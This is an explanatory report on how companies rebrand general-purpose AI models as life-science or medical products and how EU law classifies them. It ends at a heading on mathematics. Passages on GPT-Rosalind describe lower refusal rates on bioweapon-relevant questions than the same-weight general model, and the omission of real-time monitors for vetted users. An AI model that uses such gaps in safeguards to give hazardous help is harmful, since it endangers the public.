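# Rebranding general-purpose AI models as scientific or medical tools

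## Defining AI systems by purpose and by capability

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. AI companies also sell such models under scientific and medical names, for instance as research assistants for biologists or health advisers for patients. The name matters in law because legislators often classify AI products by purpose. Software for diagnosing disease generally comes under medical device law, while a model that serves only scientific research can fall outside the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. A broadly capable model might therefore gain an exemption or avoid a legal duty because of what its maker calls it.

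The debate over superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, now includes whether medicine and science should get carve-outs, which are exemptions written into a prohibition or regulation. No superintelligence ban is in force. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that would create one. Neither of the two US bills of September 2026 has become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. We can only predict how developers would label their models under such a ban, but there is a record of how developers and regulators use purpose labels under existing law.

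### A narrow system and a general one

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is an example of a narrow system. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It cannot draft a contract or write a computer program, because it has no way to take in such a request and its output is a set of atomic positions. Its narrowness comes from its design and training data, so selling it as an office assistant would not change what it can do.

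A company selling a general-purpose language model to biologists may train it further on research papers, connect it to protein databases and give it standing instructions to act as a laboratory assistant. This produces a domain-specific version, which is a general-purpose model with extra training, tools or instructions for one field. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, is an example. Extra training in biology does not necessarily remove what a model learned before, so a model sold as a biology product can probably still write software and summarise contracts unless the developer has removed those abilities.

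A domain-specific version may also have agentic capability, the ability to plan and carry out many-step tasks with tools and little supervision. Such a model could choose a protein to study, run AlphaFold on it, read the result and propose the next experiment. AlphaFold itself does none of this planning. Planning is also the ability that transfers most easily to other fields, since a model that can complete a long laboratory task has much of the ability required for a long programming task.

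### Definitions by purpose

A purpose-based legal definition classifies a product by what its maker says or means it to be for. The usual term is "intended purpose" in EU law and "intended use" in US law. Petročnik, Palmieri and Marot (2023) explained that under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a product's intended purpose determines whether it is a medical device and, if so, its risk class. EU lawmakers took the same approach to the AI Act's "high-risk" tier, which carries the heaviest duties short of prohibition. The European Commission divides that tier into AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment.

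An authority establishes an AI system's purpose by reading documents. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, lists the relevant ones: instructions for use, promotional and sales materials, the provider's statements, and technical documentation. An official can read these without a laboratory or access to the model, and a company can work out its position before launch. Legal duties also depend on the use, so using a language model to screen job applicants brings duties that using the same model to suggest recipes does not.

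The method misses any ability that the documents leave out. General-purpose models make this problem worse because they may have no particular purpose. Petročnik and her co-authors called the whole structure "rather fragile" because, without a defined purpose, nobody can say whether a general model is a medical device or which class it would fall into. They were commenting on a draft of the AI Act, whose drafters had run into the same difficulty. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) recount in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that the Commission had based its proposal on the assumption that each AI system has a specific use. That assumption no longer held once OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of the negotiations.

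The draft guidelines of 2026 are partly an attempt to fix this, but lawyers interpret them somewhat differently. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), if a provider does not clearly exclude high-risk uses of a general system, the system's intended purpose may include them, and broad disclaimers will not help. DLA Piper (2026) puts more weight on the customer, saying that the user of a multi-purpose tool decides what to do with it, and so defines its intended purpose and may take on the provider's obligations. A chatbot company would have to actively exclude medicine and hiring under the first reading, while under the second the duty would fall on the hospital or employer that uses the chatbot for those purposes. Enforcement has not settled the point. The high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses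 and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### Definitions by capability

A capability-based definition depends on what a system can do, or on a proxy such as the amount of computation used to train it. EU lawmakers added one to the AI Act after ChatGPT appeared. Under Article 3(63), which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur quotes in full in *General-purpose AI models*, a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. This holds "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", which leaves little room to argue that a product's name changes its classification. The definition still depends partly on use, because it excludes models that developers use for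 research, development or prototyping before release.

The European Commission considered what counts as a wide range of tasks in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), and concluded that a precise list of capabilities and tasks was not feasible. It chose an indicative criterion with two parts. The model's training must have used more than 10²³ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), and the model must be able to generate language, as text or speech, or generate images or video from text. The Commission included language because it believes that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings so wide a range of abilities.

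Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of a model's parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) multiplied by the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training data. A model with one billion parameters would therefore reach 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission likewise describes its threshold as typical for a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data.

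The criterion only creates a presumption. The Commission worked through examples of models that are too narrow to count, most of them with ten times the threshold amount of compute:

| Model | Training compute | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad internet text | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Likely |
| Speech transcription only | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No |
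| Image upscaling or repair only | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No |
| Music from text prompts only | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No |
| Chess or video games only | 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |
| Weather or physical systems only | 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |
| Language model without a wide range of tasks | 10²² FLOP | No | No |

AlphaFold is not among the examples, but it most resembles the model of physical systems, because it generates none of the listed outputs and performs a narrow set of tasks. A large language model sold to biologists would count as general-purpose. It generates text, its training probably took far more than 10²³ FLOP, and the exception for narrow models depends on what the model can competently do. To qualify for it, a developer would have to show that the model had lost, or never had, its other abilities. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a model below the threshold can also count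 as general-purpose if it is in fact broadly capable.

According to the same FAQ, a company that modifies another firm's general-purpose model becomes a model provider itself only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the modification would have to take more than 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold for a new model. Ordinary fine-tuning for biology or medicine takes far less, so most sellers of domain-specific versions of other companies' models will have no duties as model providers, though they may still have duties for the product they build.

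Much of the appeal of compute is that developers can estimate it easily. Direct tests of capability would take more resources because they require access to the model, specialists and some agreement on which tasks to test. But compute is a less accurate measure, and the Commission itself calls it an "imperfect proxy". Meyers and colleagues argue that it is getting worse as developers make smaller models more capable through methods such as distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. They add that agentic AI fits neither the high-risk tier nor the general-purpose category well, since much of its risk depends on how people deploy it. Amazon and Microsoft, which both develop AI models, were among the supporters of their project, though the argument about distillation can be judged on technical grounds.

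Thresholds also become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", and its provider takes on further duties such as model evaluation and incident reporting. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Act risked relying on a compute threshold from 2023 that tens of models would soon pass, and that the Commission had not committed to an update. A capability-based definition also does not account for use, so two copies of one model have the same status even if one sorts a library catalogue and the other advises patients.

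### Relabelling, redefinition and leakage

A purpose-based category can fail in at least three ways. The names for them here are working labels and have no standing in law.

Relabelling means presenting a general product under an exempt or less regulated purpose without reducing its capabilities to match. For example, a company might rename its chatbot a protein research assistant and claim a research exemption without changing the underlying model. A domain-specific version does not count as relabelling if the seller has removed the other abilities or claims no exemption.

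Redefinition changes what a category covers by changing its wording or interpretation. For example, a health regulator might issue guidance that treats symptom-checking software as a wellness product. The software would then no longer fall under medical device law, even though its code had not changed.

Leakage occurs when something made or admitted under an exemption is later used for a purpose the exemption doesn't cover. For example, a university might train a model for research, and a spin-off company might later build it into a commercial hiring tool.

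Who is responsible, if anyone, differs from case to case. Sellers relabel and authorities redefine, while leakage can happen years later through people who had no part in the original claim. A regulator who checks every product description at launch may catch relabelling but would still miss leakage. Redefinition is not always a failure, and authorities also redefine capability-based categories. The law firm Freshfields noted that the Commission's draft guidelines had set the general-purpose threshold at 10²² FLOP and that the final threshold of 10²³ would cover fewer models than expected. The Commission explained that several of its reference models below 10²³ came from academic groups and research non-profits, and that it considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

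### Labels that work in both directions

A purpose label can add or remove legal duties. If a company claims that its chatbot diagnoses skin cancer, the claim can make the chatbot a medical device under EU law. If the device needs an outside assessment, it also becomes a high-risk system under the AI Act, and both sets of rules apply. A claim that a model exists only for scientific research can instead exempt it from the AI Act.

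Developers therefore have reason to choose different labels under different rules, even for the same underlying model. A company might describe its consumer chatbot as a source of general information, because calling it "medical" would add regulatory requirements, and describe a laboratory version as a scientific instrument. A superintelligence ban with an exemption for medical AI would instead give the company a reason to call its model medical. Jones Day notes that providers in the EU have to describe the intended purpose consistently across their manuals, contracts and technical files. A sales brochure that promises diagnoses is evidence against a disclaimer in the manual.

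### Who decides

Engineers can investigate whether a model is narrow by testing what it does and fails to do, but institutions write and apply the category. For general-purpose models in the EU, the Parliament and the member states' governments wrote the definition, the Commission interprets it in non-binding guidelines, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading. Developers first classify their own models. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission but may argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced systems, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

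The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over these developers only since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, asking about model security, outside evaluations, copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. National authorities apply the rules to most other AI systems, including many products that companies build on general-purpose models. A reliable test of narrowness would help all these bodies, but they would still have to decide how many tasks make a "wide range" and whether a model that falls just short should escape the duties.

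## How a general model is turned into a science or health product

Companies build science and health products from general-purpose models in up to five layers. The first is the model itself, whose abilities depend on its parameters, or weights. The second is further training on material from one field, which changes the weights. The third is a connection to databases and software, which lets the whole system do more without changing the weights. The fourth is the product's name, which has no effect on what the system can do. The fifth is the terms of access, which determine who can use the system and may also let approved customers ask questions that the public version refuses to answer.

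Product announcements tend to cover all these layers at once, so readers can easily mistake a new set of tools for a new model. Anthropic has made its science and health products mainly by adding tools to its Claude models. OpenAI gave one version of its biology model extra training, but not the next.

### Claude for Life Sciences and Claude for Healthcare

Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it also sold for programming and office work. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences*, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83 on Protocol QA, a test of how well a model understands laboratory protocols, compared with 0.74 for Sonnet 4 and a human baseline of 0.79. The improvement over Sonnet 4 came with the new general model, so customers in other fields got it too.

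Anthropic added mainly connectors and skills for biologists. A connector lets Claude query another service, such as the research database PubMed or the laboratory notebook software Benchling. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts for one kind of task. The first scientific skill was for filtering unreliable measurements out of single-cell RNA sequencing data, which records the gene activity of individual cells. Anthropic also offered a library of prompts and help from its specialists.

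Claude for Healthcare, launched in January 2026, followed much the same pattern. Its connectors linked Claude to the coverage rules of Medicare (the US public insurance programme for older people), standard diagnosis codes and a registry of healthcare providers. Anthropic also offered business customers a service designed to meet HIPAA, the US health privacy law. One use was prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Claude looks up the coverage requirements, compares the clinical criteria with the patient's records and drafts a decision for the insurer to review.

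Press reports disagreed about whether this involved a new model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic takes aim at biotech with Claude for Life Sciences* (2025) described a customised and "redesigned" Claude, but the redesign it reported consisted of connections to laboratory tools. Kahn's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features* (2026) referred to "tailored versions" of Claude. Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* listed "models trained specifically for healthcare and life sciences tasks" among the features.

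In the same Fierce Healthcare article, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology and life sciences, contradicts that description. "These are not new models or even new products," he said, calling the launch "a coherent set of connectors" for the existing models and products. Anthropic's announcement supports his account. The company wrote that the features built on improvements to Claude's "general intelligence", and it illustrated those improvements with medical test results for Claude Opus 4.5, its latest general model at the time.

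Kauderer-Abrams is probably right, since he was describing his own product and had little to gain by making it sound less new. The reports of special training may still contain some truth. He also said that Anthropic wanted its models to reach a "superhuman-level" in healthcare, and the company may well include medical and biological material when it trains Claude. But Anthropic did not announce a separate medical model, so any such training would go into the models that all its customers use.

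The terms of access also did little to distinguish these products from ordinary Claude. Anthropic made the new connectors and skills available to all paying subscribers, including individuals on its Pro plan. The health privacy service was for business customers, but it concerns how Anthropic handles patient data and does not limit what the model can do.

Drug companies also use Claude for work outside science. Sanofi, a drug company, reports on Anthropic's product page *Claude for Life Science Teams* that about 60,000 employees use its Claude-based assistant every day, in departments including engineering and human resources. A sale to a life-science company is therefore weak evidence that the product is used only for life-science work.

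### GPT-Rosalind and the effect of further training

OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 and named it after Rosalind Franklin, whose work helped reveal the structure of DNA. OpenAI built the first version on its newest internal models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches AI model GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. A June update was based on GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship general model at the time, and kept that model's programming and tool-using abilities.

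Unlike Claude for Healthcare, the June version had its own weights. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 further on life-science data, according to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the release. The company also trained the June version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. GPT-5.5 is more cautious with these because knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher can also help someone make a weapon.

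In OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, the company compared the June version with GPT-5.5 on three tests of its own design:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind, June 2026 | Reduction in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | 25.1% | 27.5% | 7.2% |
| GeneBench | 20.4% | 21.6% | 31% |
| LabWorkBench | 55.8% | 63.2% | 5.3% |

MedChemBench covers the work of turning molecules into drugs. The model has to interpret chemical structures, predict how potent or toxic a molecule will be, and decide which candidate to improve. It also has to work backwards from a molecule to the reactions that could produce it.

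GeneBench tests models on long analyses of genetic and other biological data. The model receives realistic data and has to plan the analysis, check data quality, build a statistical model and correct problems along the way. These skills overlap heavily with ordinary data science, which may be one reason the extra biology training raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

LabWorkBench tests whether a model can predict how a change to a real laboratory procedure would affect the outcome, for example when a scientist is troubleshooting a failed experiment. OpenAI used proprietary data for this test, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The improvement was 7.4 points, the largest of the three.

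The gains look larger on OpenAI's product page for *Rosalind*, which lists a 53.7% increase in "performance per token" on GeneBench. Most of that comes from shorter answers. Accuracy rose from 20.4 to 21.6, a relative gain of about 6%, while the model used 31% fewer tokens. Dividing 1.06 by 0.69 gives about 1.53, an increase of roughly 53%. Using fewer tokens makes a model cheaper and faster to run, but a customer could easily think the figure measures how much more biology the model can do.

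The April version had also improved modestly on GPT-5.4, its general counterpart. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that it did better on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a public set of research tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that it scored 0.751 to GPT-5.4's 0.732 on BixBench, which tests data analysis in biology.

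The April version did much better in a comparison with people. OpenAI worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, on tasks that used unpublished RNA sequences. The model's best of ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th at generating sequences. OpenAI did not report how GPT-5.4 would have done on the same tasks, so we can't tell from the result how much the special training contributed.

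OpenAI ran or commissioned nearly all of these comparisons and chose which competitors to include. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*, pointed out that the company's June ranking on LifeSciBench, a broader test of research work that outside experts judged, left out Anthropic's models. The omission matters more to a laboratory choosing between products than to the question of narrowness, for which the useful comparison is between GPT-Rosalind and the general model it is built on.

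### Whether GPT-Rosalind lost any general abilities

Further training can make a model worse at things it used to do well, and a developer could in principle use this to narrow a model. OpenAI did not report doing this with GPT-Rosalind-5.5. It wrote in the system card that the model's capabilities outside biology were "comparable to GPT-5.5", and gave this as its reason for not publishing separate results for them.

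The few weaknesses OpenAI reported are small or concern biology itself. It found that GPT-Rosalind-5.5's cybersecurity abilities were "at or below" those of GPT-5.5. The model also did worse than GPT-5.5 on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments, and much worse than a freely available method at designing certain DNA sequences. None of these weaknesses amounts to a loss of programming, writing or planning ability. Outside researchers would need access to both models to check OpenAI's statement, but the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate how general its biology model was.

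OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October 2026, the same day it published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). The model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship general model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), a news report on the addendum. OpenAI added no training data and did no further fine-tuning. GPT-Rosalind-6 differs from GPT-6 Astra in which questions it will answer and who may use it.

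Any ability that depends on Astra's weights is therefore also present in the biology version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the general model for software engineering, legal documents, tax forms and updating customer records. OpenAI sells GPT-Rosalind-6 as a life-science model but treats it as having "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the highest level in the company's internal risk framework and the same level as Astra.

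OpenAI tests its models on unpublished questions, written with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, about practical knowledge that someone would need to make a biological weapon. Astra refused 29.2% of them and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. Since the two models have identical weights, the difference must come from something outside the weights, such as standing instructions or filters. OpenAI says the model still refuses requests to make biological weapons.

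Fewer refusals also raised the score. With no credit for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% of the questions correctly and Astra answered 63.3%. OpenAI scored the most common answer from 32 attempts at each question. The specialised version therefore does more of this sensitive work than the general one, even though both have the same underlying knowledge.

GPT-Rosalind-6 also scored far higher than its predecessor on ordinary research tasks:

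| OpenAI's test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 28.9% | 49.6% |
| Genomic data analysis, one attempt | 16.7% | 37.7% |
| Tasks from practising scientists | 44.0% | 61.3% |

The June biology training raised the medicinal chemistry score by 2.4 points. Moving to a newer general model raised it by 20.7 points without further biology training. The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI's figures for the older model differ between them and in October it reported results at the highest reasoning budget it had tested. OpenAI also ran the genomics test in a different setup from the one customers use. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that general progress contributed much more than specialisation did.

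Another possible explanation is that OpenAI included the biology data it collected for the earlier GPT-Rosalind in Astra's training. The special training would then have mattered more than the comparison suggests, but the general model would have gained its benefits. Under either explanation, the biology product was no narrower than Astra.

### How a general agent uses narrow tools

A general language model can work with narrow systems as well as replace them. Alongside the first GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI released a free life-science plugin for Codex, its agent for programming and other computer work. The plugin gives Codex access to more than 50 databases, literature sources and biology tools. The Decoder lists AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, among them.

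A scientist might ask the agent why a mutation makes a protein stop working. The agent chooses a suitable skill from the plugin. Each skill contains instructions for a task, such as looking up a protein's structure. The agent sends a query in the format that the tool accepts, reads the result alongside published papers, and decides whether to run another query or suggest an experiment.

OpenAI demonstrated a longer version of this in June with a second plugin, for analysing sequencing data. In the example, a scientist studies tumour DNA found in blood. The agent turns the records into an interactive notebook and picks out recurring changes, including a cancer mutation called KRAS G12C. It then looks up drugs that target the mutation and evidence of resistance to them, displays the protein's structure, and proposes follow-up work for the scientist to review.

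OpenAI lets all Codex users run the plugins with its ordinary models, but only approved customers can combine them with GPT-Rosalind, the biology model. Biologists can therefore get much of the product's usefulness without the specialised model or the vetting it requires.

In June 2026 Anthropic released a test version of Claude Science, an application in which a "generalist coordinating agent" can use more than 60 skills and connectors. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) lists several narrow models the agent can call, including Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, which predict molecular structures. The agent can also create other agents, write code and submit jobs to a laboratory's computers, with the scientist's approval. A separate reviewer agent checks citations and calculations.

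Anthropic describes Claude Science as "a public beta app, not a model", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic launches "AI workbench" for scientists using Claude*. Ordinary Pro subscribers can use it.

A rule that exempted "protein structure tools" would cover AlphaFold fairly easily. It would be harder to apply to an agent that calls AlphaFold, because the agent can also do many other things. A company could truthfully advertise the protein structure tool while selling access to a general-purpose agent.

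General models may also come to need narrow tools less. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that the models could design new proteins using only reasoning and general programming tools. It says OpenAI's latest models matched or outperformed specialised models on most of the tasks tested, but remained clearly weaker at predicting a complete protein structure. Laboratory tests showed signs that the designed proteins attached to five targets. Specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose which candidates to test, so these experiments do not show that a general model can do the whole job alone.

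### Microsoft's medical superintelligence and Google's products

Microsoft used more ambitious language for a similar design. In June 2025 it called its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, software that directs one or more models through a task, a step towards "medical superintelligence". *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) explains that the system has a language model play a panel of doctors. One role keeps a list of likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, and others challenge the leading diagnosis, watch costs and check the work.

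The researchers tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It started each case with a short summary of the patient and had to ask for further findings or order tests, each with an estimated price. A separate model released information only on request. This is closer to a doctor's work than answering multiple-choice questions, but still far from treating a patient.

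Microsoft used OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose reasoning model, for its main results. With the orchestrator, o3 diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly, while a group of practising doctors averaged 20%, and its tests cost about 20% less than theirs. A more expensive setting reached 85.5%. The doctors were generalists who had to work without colleagues, reference books or AI tools, so the comparison probably understates what they could do in a hospital.

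Without the orchestrator, o3 was correct in about 79% of cases, but the tests it ordered cost far more. Most of the diagnostic ability therefore came from the general model, and the medical layer mainly reduced the cost of testing. The orchestrator also improved the results of models from several other companies, which suggests that it does not depend on any medically trained model.

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, announced a superintelligence team and named medical superintelligence as one of its goals. He presented this as a safer kind of superintelligence, which would serve particular human needs under human control. The 2025 results came from a general model with a medical orchestrator, so they do not show that a company can build superhuman medical ability while leaving other abilities out.

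Google offers both narrow and general products. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins interact with DNA, drugs and other molecules. Google DeepMind provides a free server for non-commercial research, as well as a database of over 200 million predicted structures. Financial Express' *What is OpenAI’s GPT-Rosalind and how it differs from Google DeepMind AlphaFold* contrasts AlphaFold's predictions with GPT-Rosalind's hypotheses and research plans. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, is closer to GPT-Rosalind. It uses several agents based on the general Gemini model to propose and criticise research ideas.

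Google has also trained its small, general-purpose Gemma 3 models further for medicine, and in May 2025 it released the result, MedGemma, for anyone to download. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren et al., 2025) says that MedGemma improved on medical text and images "while maintaining the general capabilities" of the original models. The developers thus counted keeping those capabilities as a success. That is understandable, since a medical assistant also has to read, write and reason, but it gives companies a reason not to make their medical models narrow.

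### Trusted access to GPT-Rosalind

Of these products, GPT-Rosalind has the strictest terms. OpenAI offers it through trusted access, a programme that opens restricted models or capabilities to vetted users with an approved purpose. The number of organisations that can apply has grown in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 16 April | Preview opens to qualified business customers in the United States |
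| 29 May | OpenAI announces a route for government and allied biodefence users |
| Early June | Eligible organisations worldwide can apply, including those without an enterprise account |
| 11 September | Preview ends |
| 5 October | Published prices take effect |
| 15 October | OpenAI announces sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories |
| 30 October | GPT-Rosalind-6 arrives with unchanged eligibility rules |

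In April, OpenAI set out three principles for access. An organisation must do legitimate scientific research with clear public benefit, have good governance and safety oversight, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI's *Request access* form also required organisations to have procedures for reporting misconduct and preventing misuse by insiders, and to name a person accountable for safety. The person applying had to pass a government ID check and certify that the information was accurate.

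By June OpenAI was also saying that it reviewed applications for a legitimate life-science "or related" mission and a credible use for the model, and that it ran business verification and compliance checks on non-government applicants. Government bodies had their own route, which OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* linked to work such as outbreak planning and diagnostics. Infobae reported that GPT-Rosalind-6 customers must also have qualified people review the model's results before they inform experiments, publications or major decisions.

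The main criteria for access have changed little, but more kinds of organisation can now try to meet them. In April a university laboratory in Europe could not apply, but by June it could if it met the requirements. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced an academic plan that reduced the cost for eligible laboratories. Infobae describes it as a plan for US universities. Wider access does not necessarily mean weaker vetting, although having more customers makes it harder to monitor each one closely.

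OpenAI's prices give a rough idea of how it values the separate layers. Its price list, *Flagship models*, set GPT-Rosalind at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens from 5 October. OpenAI's *API Pricing* listed GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30, so GPT-Rosalind, the version with extra biology training, was slightly cheaper to use.

The version without extra training costs more than its general counterpart. A later edition of OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the GPT-6 version of Rosalind at $15 and $75. Adi's *OpenAI API pricing in 2026* gives Astra's September price as $10 and $50. If Astra's price had not changed, OpenAI was charging 50% more for the same weights with different limits and terms. Some of the difference may pay for vetting and monitoring, and some may reflect what drug companies are willing to pay. OpenAI's list also includes Astra-generation models for cybersecurity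 and law, so life science is one of several professional labels it uses.

### How far vetting restricts a general model

OpenAI has a reasonable case that trusted access is a real restriction. An anonymous user cannot simply buy GPT-Rosalind, approved customers have to limit it to staff who need it, and OpenAI can demand changes or withdraw access. A model that answered sophisticated biology questions for everyone could help someone make a weapon, but refusing them all would frustrate legitimate scientists. Vetting lets a company give those scientists answers that it withholds from the public.

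OpenAI says it monitors customers after approval for signs of weapons work, hacking and use that is "materially inconsistent" with their approved purpose. A drug company that used GPT-Rosalind to attack another firm's computers would risk losing access. This monitoring is stricter than a product name or a disclaimer, which don't require anyone to check what customers do.

But the vetting mainly restricts access to the additional answers GPT-Rosalind gives about sensitive biology. Anyone who fails it can still subscribe to a general OpenAI model for programming, planning or data analysis, and GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as that general model.

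Approved customers also receive a broad system. They use GPT-Rosalind-6 in Codex and in ChatGPT's Work mode, which OpenAI offers for many kinds of professional task. A biotech company has to write software, manage suppliers and prepare legal documents as well as study proteins. Some of that work falls within a life-science mission, and OpenAI would have to judge from limited information whether the rest is "materially inconsistent" with that mission. OpenAI accepts that its review depends on how a customer has set up the model and what information it can see.

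OpenAI also chose not to give GPT-Rosalind-5.5 the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its widely available flagship models. It relied instead on user vetting, the model's refusals and later investigation. That may be sensible for a small group of trusted laboratories, since automatic blocking would interrupt legitimate work. But an approved user with bad intentions would face fewer immediate barriers than a member of the public.

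Vetting customers is useful if a rule is meant to stop malicious people from getting a model's help with a virus. It is much less useful if lawmakers are worried about the existence of a system with very broad abilities, because the developer trains the system before it vets anyone. The developer's own staff can also use the model without going through the customer programme.

GPT-Rosalind-6 is still not a case of relabelling, because OpenAI did not use the name to claim a legal exemption in its launch announcements. OpenAI has also added checks that no law appears to require for selling the model to biologists. These checks are company policy, though, and OpenAI expanded eligibility several times in the six months after launch. A legislator who wanted to base an exemption on trusted access would have to decide who sets the criteria and who checks that the developer applies them.

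## Whether scientific research is a narrow domain

OpenAI can define a life-science mission fairly loosely because it can withdraw a customer's access to GPT-Rosalind if something goes wrong. A legal exemption for scientific research would need firmer limits, and the word "science" probably doesn't provide them.

One argument against exempting scientific research from a superintelligence ban is that research requires reading, planning, programming, using tools and working on a task for a long time. A system that can do all of this is a general agent, whatever subject it works on. Another argument is that AI research is itself a science, so permission to do science includes permission to develop better AI. The exemption could therefore cover the automated AI development that the ban aims to stop.

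Any of these steps could be wrong. Some research may need only narrow tools, AI development may be more engineering than science, and current agents may not yet be good enough at research for the exemption to matter.

### Biology with a general model

In spring 2026 Anthropic set up a research group to find out whether "general AI models" could speed up discoveries in basic biology. Anthropic reported the first result in September, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). CRISPR is the bacterial immune system that scientists adapted for gene editing, and its discovery began with an unusual repeating pattern in bacterial DNA.

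Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a very large database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search and picked out 3,500 enzymes. The company says it then narrowed these to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme.

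Recognising an odd enzyme takes knowledge of biology, but an agent can search a database, divide up the work, rank candidates and follow up an anomaly without it. An agent looking for fraud in company accounts would go through much the same steps. Anthropic says its team also trains Claude in biology, but, as with GPT-Rosalind, extra training in a field does not make a model narrow.

The discovery is modest so far. Anthropic has not worked out what the system does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the research. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told reporters that the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing.

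There is also a dispute about who found it first. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a University of Copenhagen scientist, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched their work. He says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the New York Times' reporting, he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript on the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on user conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it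 knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

Both accounts could be true. Mestre says his group analysed the same 2022 data that Anthropic's agents used, so the agents may have found the same pattern independently. If his drafts helped them, the case is much weaker evidence that Claude can judge what is worth investigating, but it would still show a general model doing much of the searching and sorting in a biology project. Mestre's extensive use of Claude for his doctoral research supports the same point.

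Anthropic also reports rapid progress on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of agentic research. Its general model Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% in September, compared with 24.7% for Fable 5, according to R&D World. These are the company's own figures, with a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model.

### Mathematics as a partial exception

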